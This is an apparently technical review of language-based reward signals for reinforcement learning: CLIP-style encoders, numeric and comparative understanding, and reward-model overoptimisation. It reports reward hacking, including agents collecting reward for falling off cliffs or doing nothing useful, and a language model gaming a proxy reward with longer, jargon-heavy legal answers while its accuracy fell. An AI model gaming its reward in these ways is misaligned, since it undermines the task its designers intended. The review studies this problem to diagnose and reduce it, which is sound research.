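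However, this probe can miss a direction that orders amounts perfectly. Suppose one entry of a vector is the amount plus some irrelevant property, and another is the amount minus that property. Adding the two entries gives twice the amount. But the absolute differences between two phrases' entries are 3 and 3 whether the phrases differ by 3 only in amount or only in the irrelevant property, so the probe cannot distinguish the two cases. A reward uses a signed direction, so a fairer test would predict the amount itself from a single vector. Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) ran such tests on word and token vectors in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* They found that two older sets of word vectors encoded magnitude accurately up to 1,000, while BERT was less exact.

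### "Above" and "below"

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested encoders on whole sentences that combine a number with a comparison. Given "Who owns over 15% of the company?", an encoder should place "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" closer to the question than the same sentence with 5%. Thirteen encoders averaged 54% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was highest on numbers such as 0.8 (62%) and no better than chance on four-digit integers.

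The encoders were much more accurate on questions that asked for more than a threshold than on those that asked for less. An encoder that ignored "above" and "below" and always favoured the larger number would get every "above" question right and every "below" question wrong. If the encoders are doing something similar, part of the problem is how they handle comparative words rather than numbers.

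The other words in a sentence also make its number harder to detect in the vector. When Deng and colleagues encoded 1,000 sentences about a shareholding that differed only in its size, neighbouring sentences had cosine similarities close to 1. Accuracy generally improved when they shortened the question to "Which number is above 200?" and the answers to bare numbers.

Deng and colleagues also trained linear regressions to predict the number from the sentence vector, which is the fairer test described above. They report the fit as adjusted R², which should never exceed 1, but all their values do. The adjustment breaks down when a vector has more entries than there are test sentences. If there were 300 test sentences (30% of 1,000), undoing the adjustment gives an ordinary R² of about 0.7 to 0.9 for the encoders built on large language models, where 1 is a perfect fit. A fitted direction could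 then recover much of the number, even though the cosines hardly reflect it. The broken formula also gives higher values to worse fits, so undoing it reverses their conclusion that numbers are easier to read from the smaller encoders.

These results suggest that it is risky to write an amount into a reward sentence, such as "stays at least 10 cm from the wall". The encoder may place "10 cm" closer to "100 cm" than to "9 cm", so it is safer to measure the distance and apply the threshold in code. Neither study tested comparisons without numbers, such as "the cube is larger", included T5, or compared text with images.

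### Which end is "more"?

Text encoders have trouble separating "larger" from "smaller" because they learn from context, and opposites appear in nearly the same contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". In GloVe, the words most similar to "small" include "large" and "big" as well as "tiny" and "little", according to *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (2019).

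One remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts trained word vectors by pushing antonyms apart and pulling synonyms together, but it needs a list of known pairs. *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings* (2020) instead trained a non-linear map on a small labelled sample. It found that the map could distinguish antonyms from synonyms in existing word vectors, so those vectors still contained the distinction.

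A reward must distinguish which of two opposite words means more, as well as recognise that they are opposites. A classifier can label "larger" and "smaller" as antonyms without indicating which one a big cube should match. The designer can set the direction of "larger" for the text vectors by subtracting the vector of "the cube is smaller" from that of "the cube is larger", but this does not settle the direction for the image vectors.

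### Learning a scale from behaviour

A trajectory encoder can learn a size scale along the vector for "the cube is larger" even if the vector itself contains no amounts. If people prefer a 5 cm cube to a 4 cm cube, and a 4 cm cube to a 3 cm cube, training pushes the three trajectories into that order along the vector.

The spacing on this scale depends on how consistently people choose the larger cube, not on the difference in centimetres. In ReCouPLe's cube experiments, the larger cube won every comparison, so the labels contain no information about how much larger it was. A feature that only marked which cube was larger would explain every preference, so the experiments do not show that the model learned a scale of size.

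Yang and colleagues rely more on the sentence vector to represent an amount. When a person watches a trajectory and says "Move higher", their method adds the sentence vector to the trajectory's vector. The sum represents an imaginary, better trajectory, which the reward model learns to prefer to the original. A penalty keeps every sentence vector close to length 1, so the vectors for "slightly higher" and "much higher" can differ in direction but not much in length. Another penalty discourages trajectory vectors longer than 1. Adding a sentence vector therefore moves a trajectory about as far as the distance from the centre of the trajectory space to its edge, and can easily put it where no real trajectory lies.

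### Counting objects in pictures

Counts are an easy kind of amount to check. CountBench is a set of photographs with two to ten objects, where guessing is right 11% of the time. *CountCLIP* (2024) reports that a standard version of CLIP picked the right number for 27.5% of the photographs, and for at most 28.9% after tuning on 2,000 counting images. The original project, *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023), tuned on about 200,000 such images and found that adding a training loss designed for counting worked much better than using the images alone.

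CLIP's text vectors have some numerical order. *Individuation in Neural Models with and without Visual Grounding* (2024) compared phrases that name different numbers of the same object. In CLIP, phrases with neighbouring numbers tended to be closer together, and small numbers were more sharply separated. In FastText, any two different numbers were far apart. Learning from pictures may therefore help an encoder order small amounts. Some evidence also supports a general direction from one to many. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) took a learned concept for groups of dogs, subtracted the one for a single dog and added the one for a bird, and the result matched pictures of groups of birds. Exact counts are less regular, since CLIP's direction for the change from two to three depends heavily on the kind of image.

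Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, looked for the stage at which counting fails. They trained a small model to count black stones in pictures of Go boards with up to 49 stones, and to count up to 99 characters in text. On boards with 50 or more stones, its accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, but a linear probe on the image encoder's output gave the right count on boards with up to 120 stones. For boards with 50 to 99 stones, the model could also detect whether a text had as many characters as the board had stones. Its accuracy was above 70% for much of that range, compared with 50% for guessing.

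A model may therefore be able to compare amounts it cannot name, which is encouraging for reasons that are comparisons. But the probe classified each of the 361 board positions separately, as holding a black stone or not, and the experimenters then added up the results. A CLIP reward uses one vector for the whole picture, and this experiment does not show that such a vector contains the count.

### Ranking images along one direction

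Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, looked for one direction per attribute that puts single image vectors in the right order, such as faces from youngest to oldest. They fitted each direction to labelled pictures by linear regression and measured the rank correlation on new ones. Averaged across seven encoders, the correlation was 0.77 and 0.86 on two collections of faces sorted by age, and between 0.73 and 0.87 on three collections of crowds sorted by number of people. A small non-linear network did only slightly better on these attributes, so most of the information about order lay along a line.

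They then replaced the fitted direction with one from CLIP's text encoder. They tried 500 single prompts and 100 pairs of prompts that describe opposite extremes, all written by a language model. The table gives the rank correlations for some of the attributes.

| Attribute (collection) | One prompt | Difference of two prompts | Fitted to images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (Adience) | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
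| Crowd size (UCF-QNRF) | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Head tilted up or down | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Head turned left or right | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Image quality (KonIQ-10k) | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Age of the photograph | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.79 |

CLIP's image vectors contain far more information about order than its text directions can recover, even after a search through hundreds of wordings. A designer who writes one sentence and uses it untested would probably do worse. Subtraction helped on seven of the eleven tests, including those for age and image quality, but hurt on all three crowd datasets. The search covered only 100 pairs, so it may also have been less likely to find a good one.

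Some attributes are missing from CLIP's image vectors, so no sentence could recover them. For heads leaning towards one shoulder, even the fitted directions had a correlation of only 0.06. DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, reached 0.51 on this attribute and 0.80 on heads turned left or right. This matters for tasks such as turning a handle, though the results for heads may not carry over.

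Pictures are often a better source for a direction than words. On Adience, Sonthalia and colleagues subtracted the vector of one very young face from that of one very old face. The resulting direction had an average correlation of about 0.75, close to that of the best text difference.

A direction fitted to pictures can still track something other than the intended concept. One fitted to aesthetic ratings in a large photography collection had a correlation of 0.45 with quality ratings in another collection, but also 0.49 with the number of people in one of the crowd collections. An agent that uses this direction as a reward for attractive pictures might therefore increase its reward by putting more people in them.

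### "Larger" as a direction in CLIP

Sonthalia and colleagues did not test size. *Finetuning CLIP to Reason about Pairwise Differences* (Sam, Willmott and colleagues, 2024) has the closest test. It subtracted one image vector from another and checked whether the result had a positive dot product with the vector of "The first image is larger". With pictures of large and small mammals, CLIP was right 54.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A similar test of yellow against blue flowers gave 53.0%, so the difficulty isn't limited to size.

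Part of the problem is that CLIP learned from captions of single pictures, which seldom describe how one picture differs from another. Sam and colleagues therefore had a language model describe the differences between pairs of captions, producing about 560,000 comparisons from 1,000 photographs. They tuned only the text encoder, to move each description's vector towards the difference between the two image vectors. Accuracy rose to 67.4% on size and 64.9% on colour. The image vectors had not changed, so they must already have contained some of the information that the original sentence vectors did not pick out.

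Sam and colleagues compared the difference between two class-name vectors, such as "crab" minus "lobster", with the vector of a sentence that describes how the two classes differ. On five data sets, the average cosine ranged from −0.19 to 0.08 before tuning and from −0.07 to 0.27 afterwards, so the two directions were at best weakly aligned even after tuning. A comparative sentence and a difference between two descriptions are therefore not interchangeable as directions, and a designer should test both on pictures from the task.

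The mammal test also concerned each species' usual size rather than its size in the picture, so CLIP could get some answers right by recognising the species. Recognising the category doesn't help an encoder compare two cubes of different sizes. It has to judge their size from the picture, where a small cube near the camera can look larger than a big cube further away.

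## What do agents learn when the reward is similarity to a sentence?

When both encoders are frozen, an agent can learn only from what the sentence and image vectors already contain. If an agent rewarded for similarity to "a humanoid robot kneeling" never learns to kneel, the sentence vector may point the wrong way, or the image encoder may give kneeling and standing nearly the same vector. The reward may also be fine, and the agent may never have found the pose. Telling these causes apart requires changing one while holding the others fixed, which few experiments with trained agents do.

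### Eight poses for a humanoid

The basic reward of Rocamonde and colleagues is the cosine similarity between the sentence vector t and the vector v(s) of a picture of the current state s:

R(s) = cos(t, v(s))

A 2023 study trained a simulated humanoid to hold eight poses, using CLIP to reward similarity to one sentence for each pose. The researchers ran the training four times per pose and kept the version with the highest CLIP reward. One of them then watched 100 attempts and counted an attempt as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of the time steps.

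The robot succeeded in every attempt at kneeling, sitting in a lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It succeeded in 64% of attempts at putting its hands on its hips, but it never succeeded at standing on one leg or crossing its arms.

The researchers' explanations for the three failures are conjectures. The simulated robot has round feet, so standing on one leg may be physically impossible, in which case neither encoder caused that failure. Hands on hips and crossed arms look much like ordinary standing, and the researchers suspect that CLIP cannot distinguish such similar poses. Either the image encoder or the text encoder could be responsible. A linear probe trained on pictures of crossed and uncrossed arms would help determine which, because a successful probe would show that the image vectors contain information about the pose.

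The effect of rendering is easier to trace because the sentence vector stayed the same, so the gains came from changes to the images. The robot succeeded at kneeling in 36% of attempts with the simulator's original colours and 91% with more realistic ones. A better camera position raised this to 100%. In a simpler task, driving a car up a hill, training failed with the plain graphics and succeeded once the hill had a realistic texture.

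The size of the encoder mattered just as much. Three smaller versions of CLIP produced no successful kneeling, while the largest then available produced 100%. Larger versions change the image and text encoders together, so this result does not show which one had prevented success. Agreement between the reward and human labels improved smoothly with size, so a modest improvement in a reward can either have no effect on the agent's success rate or raise it from 0% to 100%. These figures are for the encoders of 2023 and do not show what later ones can do.

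### A second sentence as a baseline

The goal-baseline version adds a neutral sentence, such as "a humanoid robot". Let g, b and s be the vectors of the goal sentence, the baseline sentence and the picture, all scaled to length 1. The reward is

R = 1 − ½ |α proj(s) + (1 − α)s − g|²

where proj(s) is the point closest to s on the straight line through b and g. If α = 0, the formula reduces to the ordinary cosine. If α = 1, it discards everything about the picture except its position along the line. Expanding the square shows what happens in between:

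R = (1 − α)² (s·g) + [1 − (1 − α)²] (1 − m²/2)

Here m is the distance from proj(s) to g. The reward is a weighted average of the plain cosine and a score for the position along the line. At α = 0.5, the weights are 25% and 75%.

Suppose the goal and baseline sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.9. A picture of a kneeling robot in a cluttered room scores 0.28 with the goal sentence and 0.25 with the baseline. A clear picture of a standing robot scores 0.29 with the goal sentence and 0.30 with the baseline.

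| α | Reward for kneeling | Reward for standing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.280 | 0.290 |
| 0.5 | 0.811 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.988 | 0.970 |

The plain cosine gives the standing robot more reward because its picture matches "humanoid robot" better. The baseline corrects this. As long as pictures fall before g on the line through b and g, setting α = 1 ranks them exactly as the difference vector g − b would.

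The correction relies on the line containing everything that matters, and Rocamonde and colleagues warned that it may not. Both sentences mention a robot, for instance, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the information about the robot. With α = 1, a picture could get a high reward for resembling the change from standing to kneeling even if the robot were barely recognisable. They therefore tuned α, and found that most intermediate values did better than 0 or 1.

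The evidence for the baseline is thin because all eight poses used α = 0. In a separate test on kneeling, the baseline improved the reward's agreement with human labels, especially for the smaller encoders, but it was not shown to make the humanoid succeed more often.

### Multiplying a change in the picture by a change in the sentence

Another reward subtracts on both sides. Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, tested a version that they credit to an earlier method called ZeST:

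r = (v_now − v_start)·(t_goal − t_inverse)

If the task is to open a microwave, t_goal is the vector of the instruction to open it, and t_inverse is the vector of the instruction to close it. Subtracting t_inverse removes what the two instructions share.

Subtracting v_start, the embedding of the first picture, sets the reward to zero at the start of each attempt. Because v_start is constant within an attempt, subtracting it doesn't change which of two pictures from that attempt scores higher. If the picture's score along the text direction rises from 0.20 to 0.25 as the door opens, the reward rises from 0 to 0.05. An agent that leaves the scene unchanged gets no reward, however long it waits.

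Adeniji and colleagues plotted this reward, along with two based on video encoders, over successful demonstrations of robot tasks. All three were noisy and did not rise steadily as the robot approached the goal. Because the demonstrations succeeded, the agent's behavior can't explain this, but the plots don't show how much of the problem came from the text encoder and how much from the image encoder. The researchers concluded that such rewards were too unreliable to train a robot to completion, so they used them only for pretraining, before training the robot on rewards written by hand. Even in pretraining, the language reward had a weight of 10%, with the other 90% on a reward for exploring unfamiliar states.

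They also ran a version of the control that the ReCouPLe experiments lacked. Using R3M, an encoder trained on videos of people, they pretrained one agent with relevant instructions and another with snippets of Shakespeare. Without the exploration reward, the two agents learned to pick up a cup about equally well. Faster learning after pretraining therefore doesn't by itself show that the meaning of the sentences guided the agent. With the exploration reward, the Shakespeare agent did much worse, so relevance mattered in that setting. The CLIP difference reward also worked reasonably well for pretraining on this task, but they did not repeat the Shakespeare test with it.

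### Left hand or right hand

*Bridging Environments and Language with Rendering Functions and Vision-Language Models* (Cachet, Dance and Sigaud, 2024) provides the clearest case of a fault in the sentence vector. Cachet, Dance and Sigaud used a large CLIP-type encoder to compare two descriptions of a standing humanoid, one with its left hand in the air and one with its right. The cosine similarity of their sentence vectors was 0.9978.

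This limits how far the two rewards can differ. Both vectors have length 1, so

|t₁ − t₂|² = 2 − 2 × 0.9978 = 0.0044

and the distance between them is 0.066. For any picture vector v of length 1,

|t₁·v − t₂·v| ≤ |t₁ − t₂| |v| = 0.066

No picture, whatever it shows, can score more than 0.066 higher on one sentence than on the other.

The reward could still work despite that limit. In the five tasks where Cachet and colleagues' agent fell furthest short of its target pose, the gap in score was only about 0.05. A difference of 0.066 would be enough to tell the hands apart, but a picture reaches it only if its vector points exactly along t₁ − t₂. So the researchers moved the robot in small steps from one raised hand to the other and recorded both scores. The scores rose and fell together, as they did with a video of a real person. An agent trained on the "left hand" sentence would therefore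 get little guidance about which hand to raise.

Cachet and colleagues blame the text encoder, and the cosine similarity of 0.9978 between the two sentences supports this explanation because it is computed from text alone. But the image encoder might have the same weakness. One could subtract one sentence vector from the other and scale the result to length 1, which would magnify the difference about 15 times. If this direction still failed to separate the two poses, a probe on the image vectors could show whether they distinguish left from right at all.

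### Separating the reward from the robot's skill

Most experiments train an agent directly on the similarity reward, so a bad result could come from the reward or from the training. To separate these causes, Cachet and colleagues first searched 2.5 million stored robot poses for the one whose pictures best matched the sentence, then used a separately trained controller to move the robot into that pose. The reward is at fault if the search picks the wrong pose, and the controller is at fault if the robot can't reach the right one.

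For "holding a blue box with its arms", the search found a suitable pose, but the controller had never learned to hold the box. In other tasks, the search chose a pose with the robot floating in mid-air. The controller made the robot jump towards that position, so the error was in the reward. The researchers suggest that the image encoder mistook the horizon for something to sit or lie on.

A third kind of failure is harder to attribute to a single component. When the robot did a plank, it scored about 0.05 lower than the target because an irrelevant box was still in view. The box changed the picture vector, and this affected the score because the sentence vector was not perpendicular to that change. Both encoders therefore contributed, as did the controller, which moved too slowly to leave the box behind.

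A single image sometimes lacks the information needed to judge a pose. In a front view, a robot may seem to touch a box that is far behind it, and no encoder can reliably recover the distance. Averaging the scores from three cameras helped. Poses chosen from the front view alone scored 0.626 from the front but 0.584 from the left, while poses chosen with three views scored 0.615 from the front and 0.610 from the left.

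The score for a fixed sentence also fluctuated, passing through at least seven peaks as the robot's joints moved by less than one degree. The sentence vector cannot cause this, because it stays the same while the picture changes. At each peak, any small movement lowers the agent's reward, even if the pose is far from the one the designer wanted. Cachet and colleagues made the score smoother by training a small network to approximate the encoder's output.

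### Rewards for the wrong behaviour

An agent learns whatever raises its reward, so it will also learn behaviour that scores well without fulfilling the instruction. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied such false positives in the platform game Montezuma's Revenge, the survival game Crafter, and Minigrid, where the agent must reach objects in a given order across a set of rooms. They first tuned CLIP on recordings of each game, including deliberately mismatched examples, and then froze it while the agents learned. This tuning gave their encoders an advantage over CLIP as released.

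Before training any agent, the researchers took recordings that matched their instructions and created mismatches by negating the instruction, reversing the frames, removing one of two steps, or swapping the order of the steps. The mismatched pairs still got high scores. The paper compares this to confusing "take the red pill" with "take the blue pill", or rewarding an agent that picks up a tool but never repairs the machine.

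Negating an instruction changes only the text, so that failure comes from the sentence vector or from how the reward model matches it to the recordings. Playing the frames backwards changes only the recording. One of the two reward models, Pixl2R, takes only the latest frame as input, so its encoder gets no information about the order of steps and a better sentence vector could not help. The other, ELLM−, uses several frames.

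Huang and colleagues then trained agents with these rewards and compared them with DEIR, which rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations and ignores language. The scores below combine the success rates on each game's subtasks, and higher is better.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty (DEIR) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
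| Similarity (Pixl2R) | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity (ELLM−) | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Novelty and Pixl2R | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Novelty and ELLM− | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

On its own, the similarity reward never did better than no extra reward, and in Minigrid and Crafter it did much worse. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected reward even for falling off cliffs.

Some of the Crafter agents' poor performance came from their instructions rather than the encoders. The agents followed a fixed list of instructions for mining a diamond, which did not cover events such as a zombie attack. This weakens the paper's most striking observation, that an agent can do badly even when 98% of the rewards on test recordings are correct, because only the Crafter models reached 98%. The Minigrid models reached 70–73%.

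The way the reward added up was also a problem. An agent collected its similarity score at every step, and the system moved on to the next instruction once the total reached 2. If an irrelevant picture scored 0.2, an agent could complete the instruction by doing nothing useful for ten steps.

### Are false rewards worse than missing ones?

Huang and colleagues studied reward errors without an encoder by calculating rewards directly from the agent's position in Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to get through three rooms. Learning speed in the table is the area under the curve of total reward during training. The novelty reward here was RND, an older method than DEIR.

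| Extra reward | Success | Learning speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – |
| Correct subgoals | 100% | 0.287 |
| Novelty | 100% | 0.550 |
| Novelty and correct subgoals | 100% | 0.608 |
| Novelty, with small rewards for being near a subgoal | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Novelty, with subgoals rewarded in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

When the reward ignored the order of the subgoals, the agent kept walking towards the exit door, the last subgoal, without first fetching the key. This experiment used no sentence vector or image encoder, so a reward that ignores order can ruin training by itself.

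Huang and colleagues treat the agent trained with only the novelty reward as a case where all the instruction rewards are missing. It beat both agents with false rewards, so they conclude that false rewards do more harm than missing ones. But the novelty reward alone was enough to solve these rooms, so the missing rewards did little harm. Without the novelty reward, removing the subgoal rewards cut success from 100% to 0%. So which error is worse depends on whether the agent has another way to explore.

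A second experiment either removed the rewards for some percentage of the subgoals or scattered small false rewards over the same percentage of the map. The false rewards did more damage, but a percentage of the map contains far more places than the same percentage of a short list of subgoals, so the two errors were not equal in size. The paper's theorem also does not show that false rewards are worse than missing ones. It guarantees an upper limit on one part of the agent's loss only if the reward never overestimates progress, and an agent without that guarantee does not necessarily do worse.

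The proposed remedy, BiMI, rewards each instruction only once, when the similarity passes a threshold that about 90% of true matches reach. It also lowers the reward for instructions that pass too often. If an instruction passed the threshold in 30% of steps during the previous round of training, its reward falls from 1 to 0.7. In Minigrid, BiMI raised Pixl2R's score from 12.4 to 37.5 and ELLM−'s from 19.4 to 33.6. With the novelty reward added, the scores were 57.7 and 56.2, hardly better than the 55.5 for novelty alone. In Montezuma's Revenge, the combination raised the score from 0.174 to 0.267 with Pixl2R and 0.279 with ELLM−. In Crafter, both combinations scored below the agent with no extra reward.

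### Reward-Zero and the starting picture

The method of Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, published in March 2026, keeps both CLIP encoders frozen and uses the starting picture v₀ as the baseline:

Φ = 0.7 cos(v, t) − 0.3 cos(v, v₀)

The first term rewards similarity to a sentence such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open". The second rewards the agent for making the scene look different from how it began, regardless of the sentence. If the robot knocks something over and this lowers the similarity to the starting picture by 0.1, Φ rises by 0.03, as much as it would if the similarity to the sentence rose by 0.043.

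Zhang and colleagues tested Φ on six successful robot attempts, using four pictures from each, ordered from start to finish. Φ rose in 13 of the 18 steps between consecutive pictures, compared with nine expected by chance. It rose at every step in only two of the six attempts. It was higher at the finish than at the start in all six, which they describe as perfect detection of a large change. But the second term almost guarantees this result. If the last picture has a similarity of 0.8 to the first, that term adds 0.06, and Φ rises unless the similarity to the sentence falls by more than 0.086.

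They attribute the weak results on fine tasks to the image encoder, which divides the picture into 32-pixel squares. In a task where the robot inserts a peg into a hole, the peg is only about seven pixels long in CLIP's input and can fit inside one square.

An alternative method used one model to describe each picture in words and another to compare the description with the goal sentence. It got at most 12 of the 18 steps right, one fewer than CLIP, but its errors were different. The first model sometimes described a peg lying on the table as partially inserted, and the second gave similar sentence vectors to different descriptions.

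Agents trained with Reward-Zero learned faster and succeeded more often in tasks such as walking a four-legged robot to a target, but they also received a detailed handwritten reward. The experimenters varied the weight of the language reward and how often they computed it, but not the sentence, so the improvement could partly come from rewarding any change in the scene. The method also adds a bonus for nearing completion, with a default threshold of Φ = 0.7. CLIP's similarity between a picture and a matching sentence is usually below 0.35. Unless the software rescales Φ first, this would keep Φ below 0.25 and the bonus at about 1% of its full size.

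### MARVL and the goal picture

In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the CLIP vectors of images of five Meta-World tasks, taken from three camera positions. The vectors grouped by camera position, not by task. This more basic fault lies in the image encoder, because the comparison involved no sentences and no trained agent.

MARVL, published in February 2026, tunes the image encoder on 500 pictures to separate the scene from the viewpoint, so its two encoders are no longer both frozen. It divides each task into stages and gives each stage a sentence and a goal picture. Like the goal-baseline reward, it uses a neutral sentence, "robot arm", and projects the text vector onto the difference between the stage's sentence and the neutral one. It also projects the current picture onto the difference between the goal picture and the starting picture. The reward is the cosine of the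 two projections, after a filter that suppresses low scores.

The second projection leaves the sentence with little influence on the reward. At full strength, it maps every picture to a point on the line from the starting picture to the goal picture, so two pictures at the same point get the same reward for any sentence. The sentence can still change how the reward rises or falls along the line, but the goal picture determines what counts as progress.

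On eight Meta-World tasks, agents trained with MARVL and a simple reward for success did better than those trained with earlier CLIP-type rewards. On pushing an object and opening a door, they also beat agents trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward. When Zhou and colleagues removed the projections, the agents reached the same final success more slowly. Using the original image encoder lowered performance on Meta-World and lowered it severely in a second simulator with a different robot. In these tasks, repairing the image encoder helped more than refining the sentence direction.

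## How much reward error follows from a wrong direction?

A sentence vector that points slightly the wrong way may do almost no harm, or it may reverse the reward. The effect depends on the size of the error, how much each feature varies between trajectories, and how hard training pushes the agent to raise its score.

Let w be the direction the designer intended and v the direction the reward model uses, both of length 1, and let ρ be their cosine similarity. A trajectory with feature vector x should receive the reward w·x but receives v·x.

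### If every feature varies equally

Suppose the features follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with the same spread in every direction. Take two random trajectories and let d be the difference between their feature vectors. The designer prefers the first trajectory if w·d is positive, and the reward model prefers it if v·d is positive. Both signs depend only on the part of d that lies in the plane of w and v, and this part is equally likely to point in any direction. In that plane, the line perpendicular to w separates the designer's two choices, and the line perpendicular to v separates the reward model's. The lines cross at the angle arccos(ρ). The two disagree when d falls into either of the two wedges between the lines, which together cover 2 arccos(ρ) out of 2π. Therefore

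P(agree) = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π

An agent also selects trajectories with high scores. We can write w as ρv + √(1 − ρ²)u, where u is perpendicular to v. With equal spread in all directions, a trajectory's position along v gives no information about its position along u, so selecting for high v·x leaves the average of u·x at zero. Selection that raises v·x by s therefore raises w·x by ρs on average. The last column of the table applies this to picking the best of 100 random trajectories, which raises the score by about 2.5 standard deviations.

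| Cosine ρ | Angle | Random pairs ranked as intended | Gain along w from the best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26° | 86% | 2.26 |
| 0.7 | 46° | 75% | 1.76 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 67% | 1.25 |
| 0 | 90° | 50% | 0 |

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive the same result in another form in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If a proxy reward (the score that training uses in place of the true reward) equals the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise, the share of any proxy gain that reflects true reward is the true reward's variance divided by the proxy's, which is ρ². Because the proxy's standard deviation is 1/ρ times the true reward's, a gain of one standard deviation in the proxy corresponds to a gain of ρ standard deviations in the true reward.

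### If some features vary more than others

Real features do not vary equally. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the features. The covariance-weighted cosine is

ρ_Σ = wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw × vᵀΣv)

This is the correlation between the intended score and the actual one. For Gaussian features it replaces ρ in both formulas, with gains measured in standard deviations of each score. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this correlation to define a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward over the behaviour of some base policy, such as ordinary human driving.

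A small error in direction can dominate the score if it lies along a feature that varies widely. Let w be pure size and let v be 0.98 size plus 0.2 camera position. The plain cosine is then 0.98, and the first formula gives 94% agreement. If the standard deviation of camera position is ten times that of size, camera position contributes 0.2² × 10² = 4 to the variance of the score, while size contributes only 0.96. The covariance-weighted cosine is then 0.98/√4.96 = 0.44, and agreement falls to 64%. Zhou and colleagues found that CLIP vectors group by camera position instead of by task, which suggests that such features exist.

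Even a large error in the direction does no harm if the error is towards a feature that never varies. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant ranks attempts of equal length correctly.

### Size, colour and the missing evidence

Suppose the designer wants to reward size, but the sentence vector is v = 0.8 size + 0.6 redness, which has a cosine of 0.8 with the size direction. In training, the larger cube is one unit higher on both size and redness.

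| Scenes | Lead in size | Lead in redness | Lead in score | Probability of preferring the larger cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 80% |
| Colours swapped | 1 | −1 | 0.2 | 55% |
| Swapped, colour differences doubled | 1 | −2 | −0.4 | 40% |

The intended direction would give a lead of 1 in every row. After the swap, v still narrowly picks the right cube, but the choice reverses once the colour difference exceeds 1.33 times the size difference. Doubling the colour differences in training would have raised the training lead from 1.4 to 2.0. The conditions that cause the largest errors after the swap therefore also give the reward model its largest leads before it.

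Accuracy on similar data cannot reveal the error. Every training pair differs by the same amount in size and redness, so any direction whose two weights have a positive sum ranks all of them correctly. This includes pure redness and −0.6 size + 0.8 redness, which prefers the smaller of two cubes of the same colour. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not separate these directions. On the training scenes, each has a covariance-weighted cosine of exactly 1 with w. For v, the cosine stays at 1 after the plain swap and becomes −1 when the colour differences double. In Hwang and colleagues' image experiments, a reward model trained on the Pull task alone ranked 100% of ordinary held-out pairs correctly, but only 5.3% of colour-swapped ones.

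Held-out accuracy is still useful for comparing reward models that share the same undetected fault. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that language reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation about equally well, regardless of their size or amount of training data. They drew the training and held-out comparisons from the same source, so neither set could reveal a fault in that source.

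### What optimisation adds

An agent searches for the trajectories that score highest, whereas a test set contains randomly sampled pairs. Among trajectories with equal true reward, the agent therefore favours those that v overrates. The selection formula already includes this effect, and under its assumptions the true reward keeps rising, but more slowly than the score. Measured true rewards are often lower than the formula predicts.

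Gao and colleagues let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and tracked the gold score. With best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

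The gold score follows d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. The formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 sampled answers per prompt, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the formula becomes d(α − β log d).

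Shifting a Gaussian by s standard deviations produces a KL divergence of s²/2, so the selection formula predicts a linear gain of ρ√2 × d. The α term can therefore be read as reflecting the ordinary loss from an imperfect direction. The β term can be read as measuring how the relation between proxy and true reward worsens as behaviour moves away from the training data. Larger proxy models had a smaller β.

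In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training a language model on legal questions raised its proxy reward while its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. After training, 141 answers changed from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. The answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon. These features had the same role as redness in the cube example.

More comparisons delay the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for an idealised model that the achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the data-limited maximum gain by only about 40%. Their experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model fit this curve well, though for the smallest proxy a plain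 logarithm fits almost as well. Their proof also assumes that comparisons are chosen independently of the rewards. When size and redness always coincide, adding comparisons does not fully recover the intended reward.

### When the true reward falls

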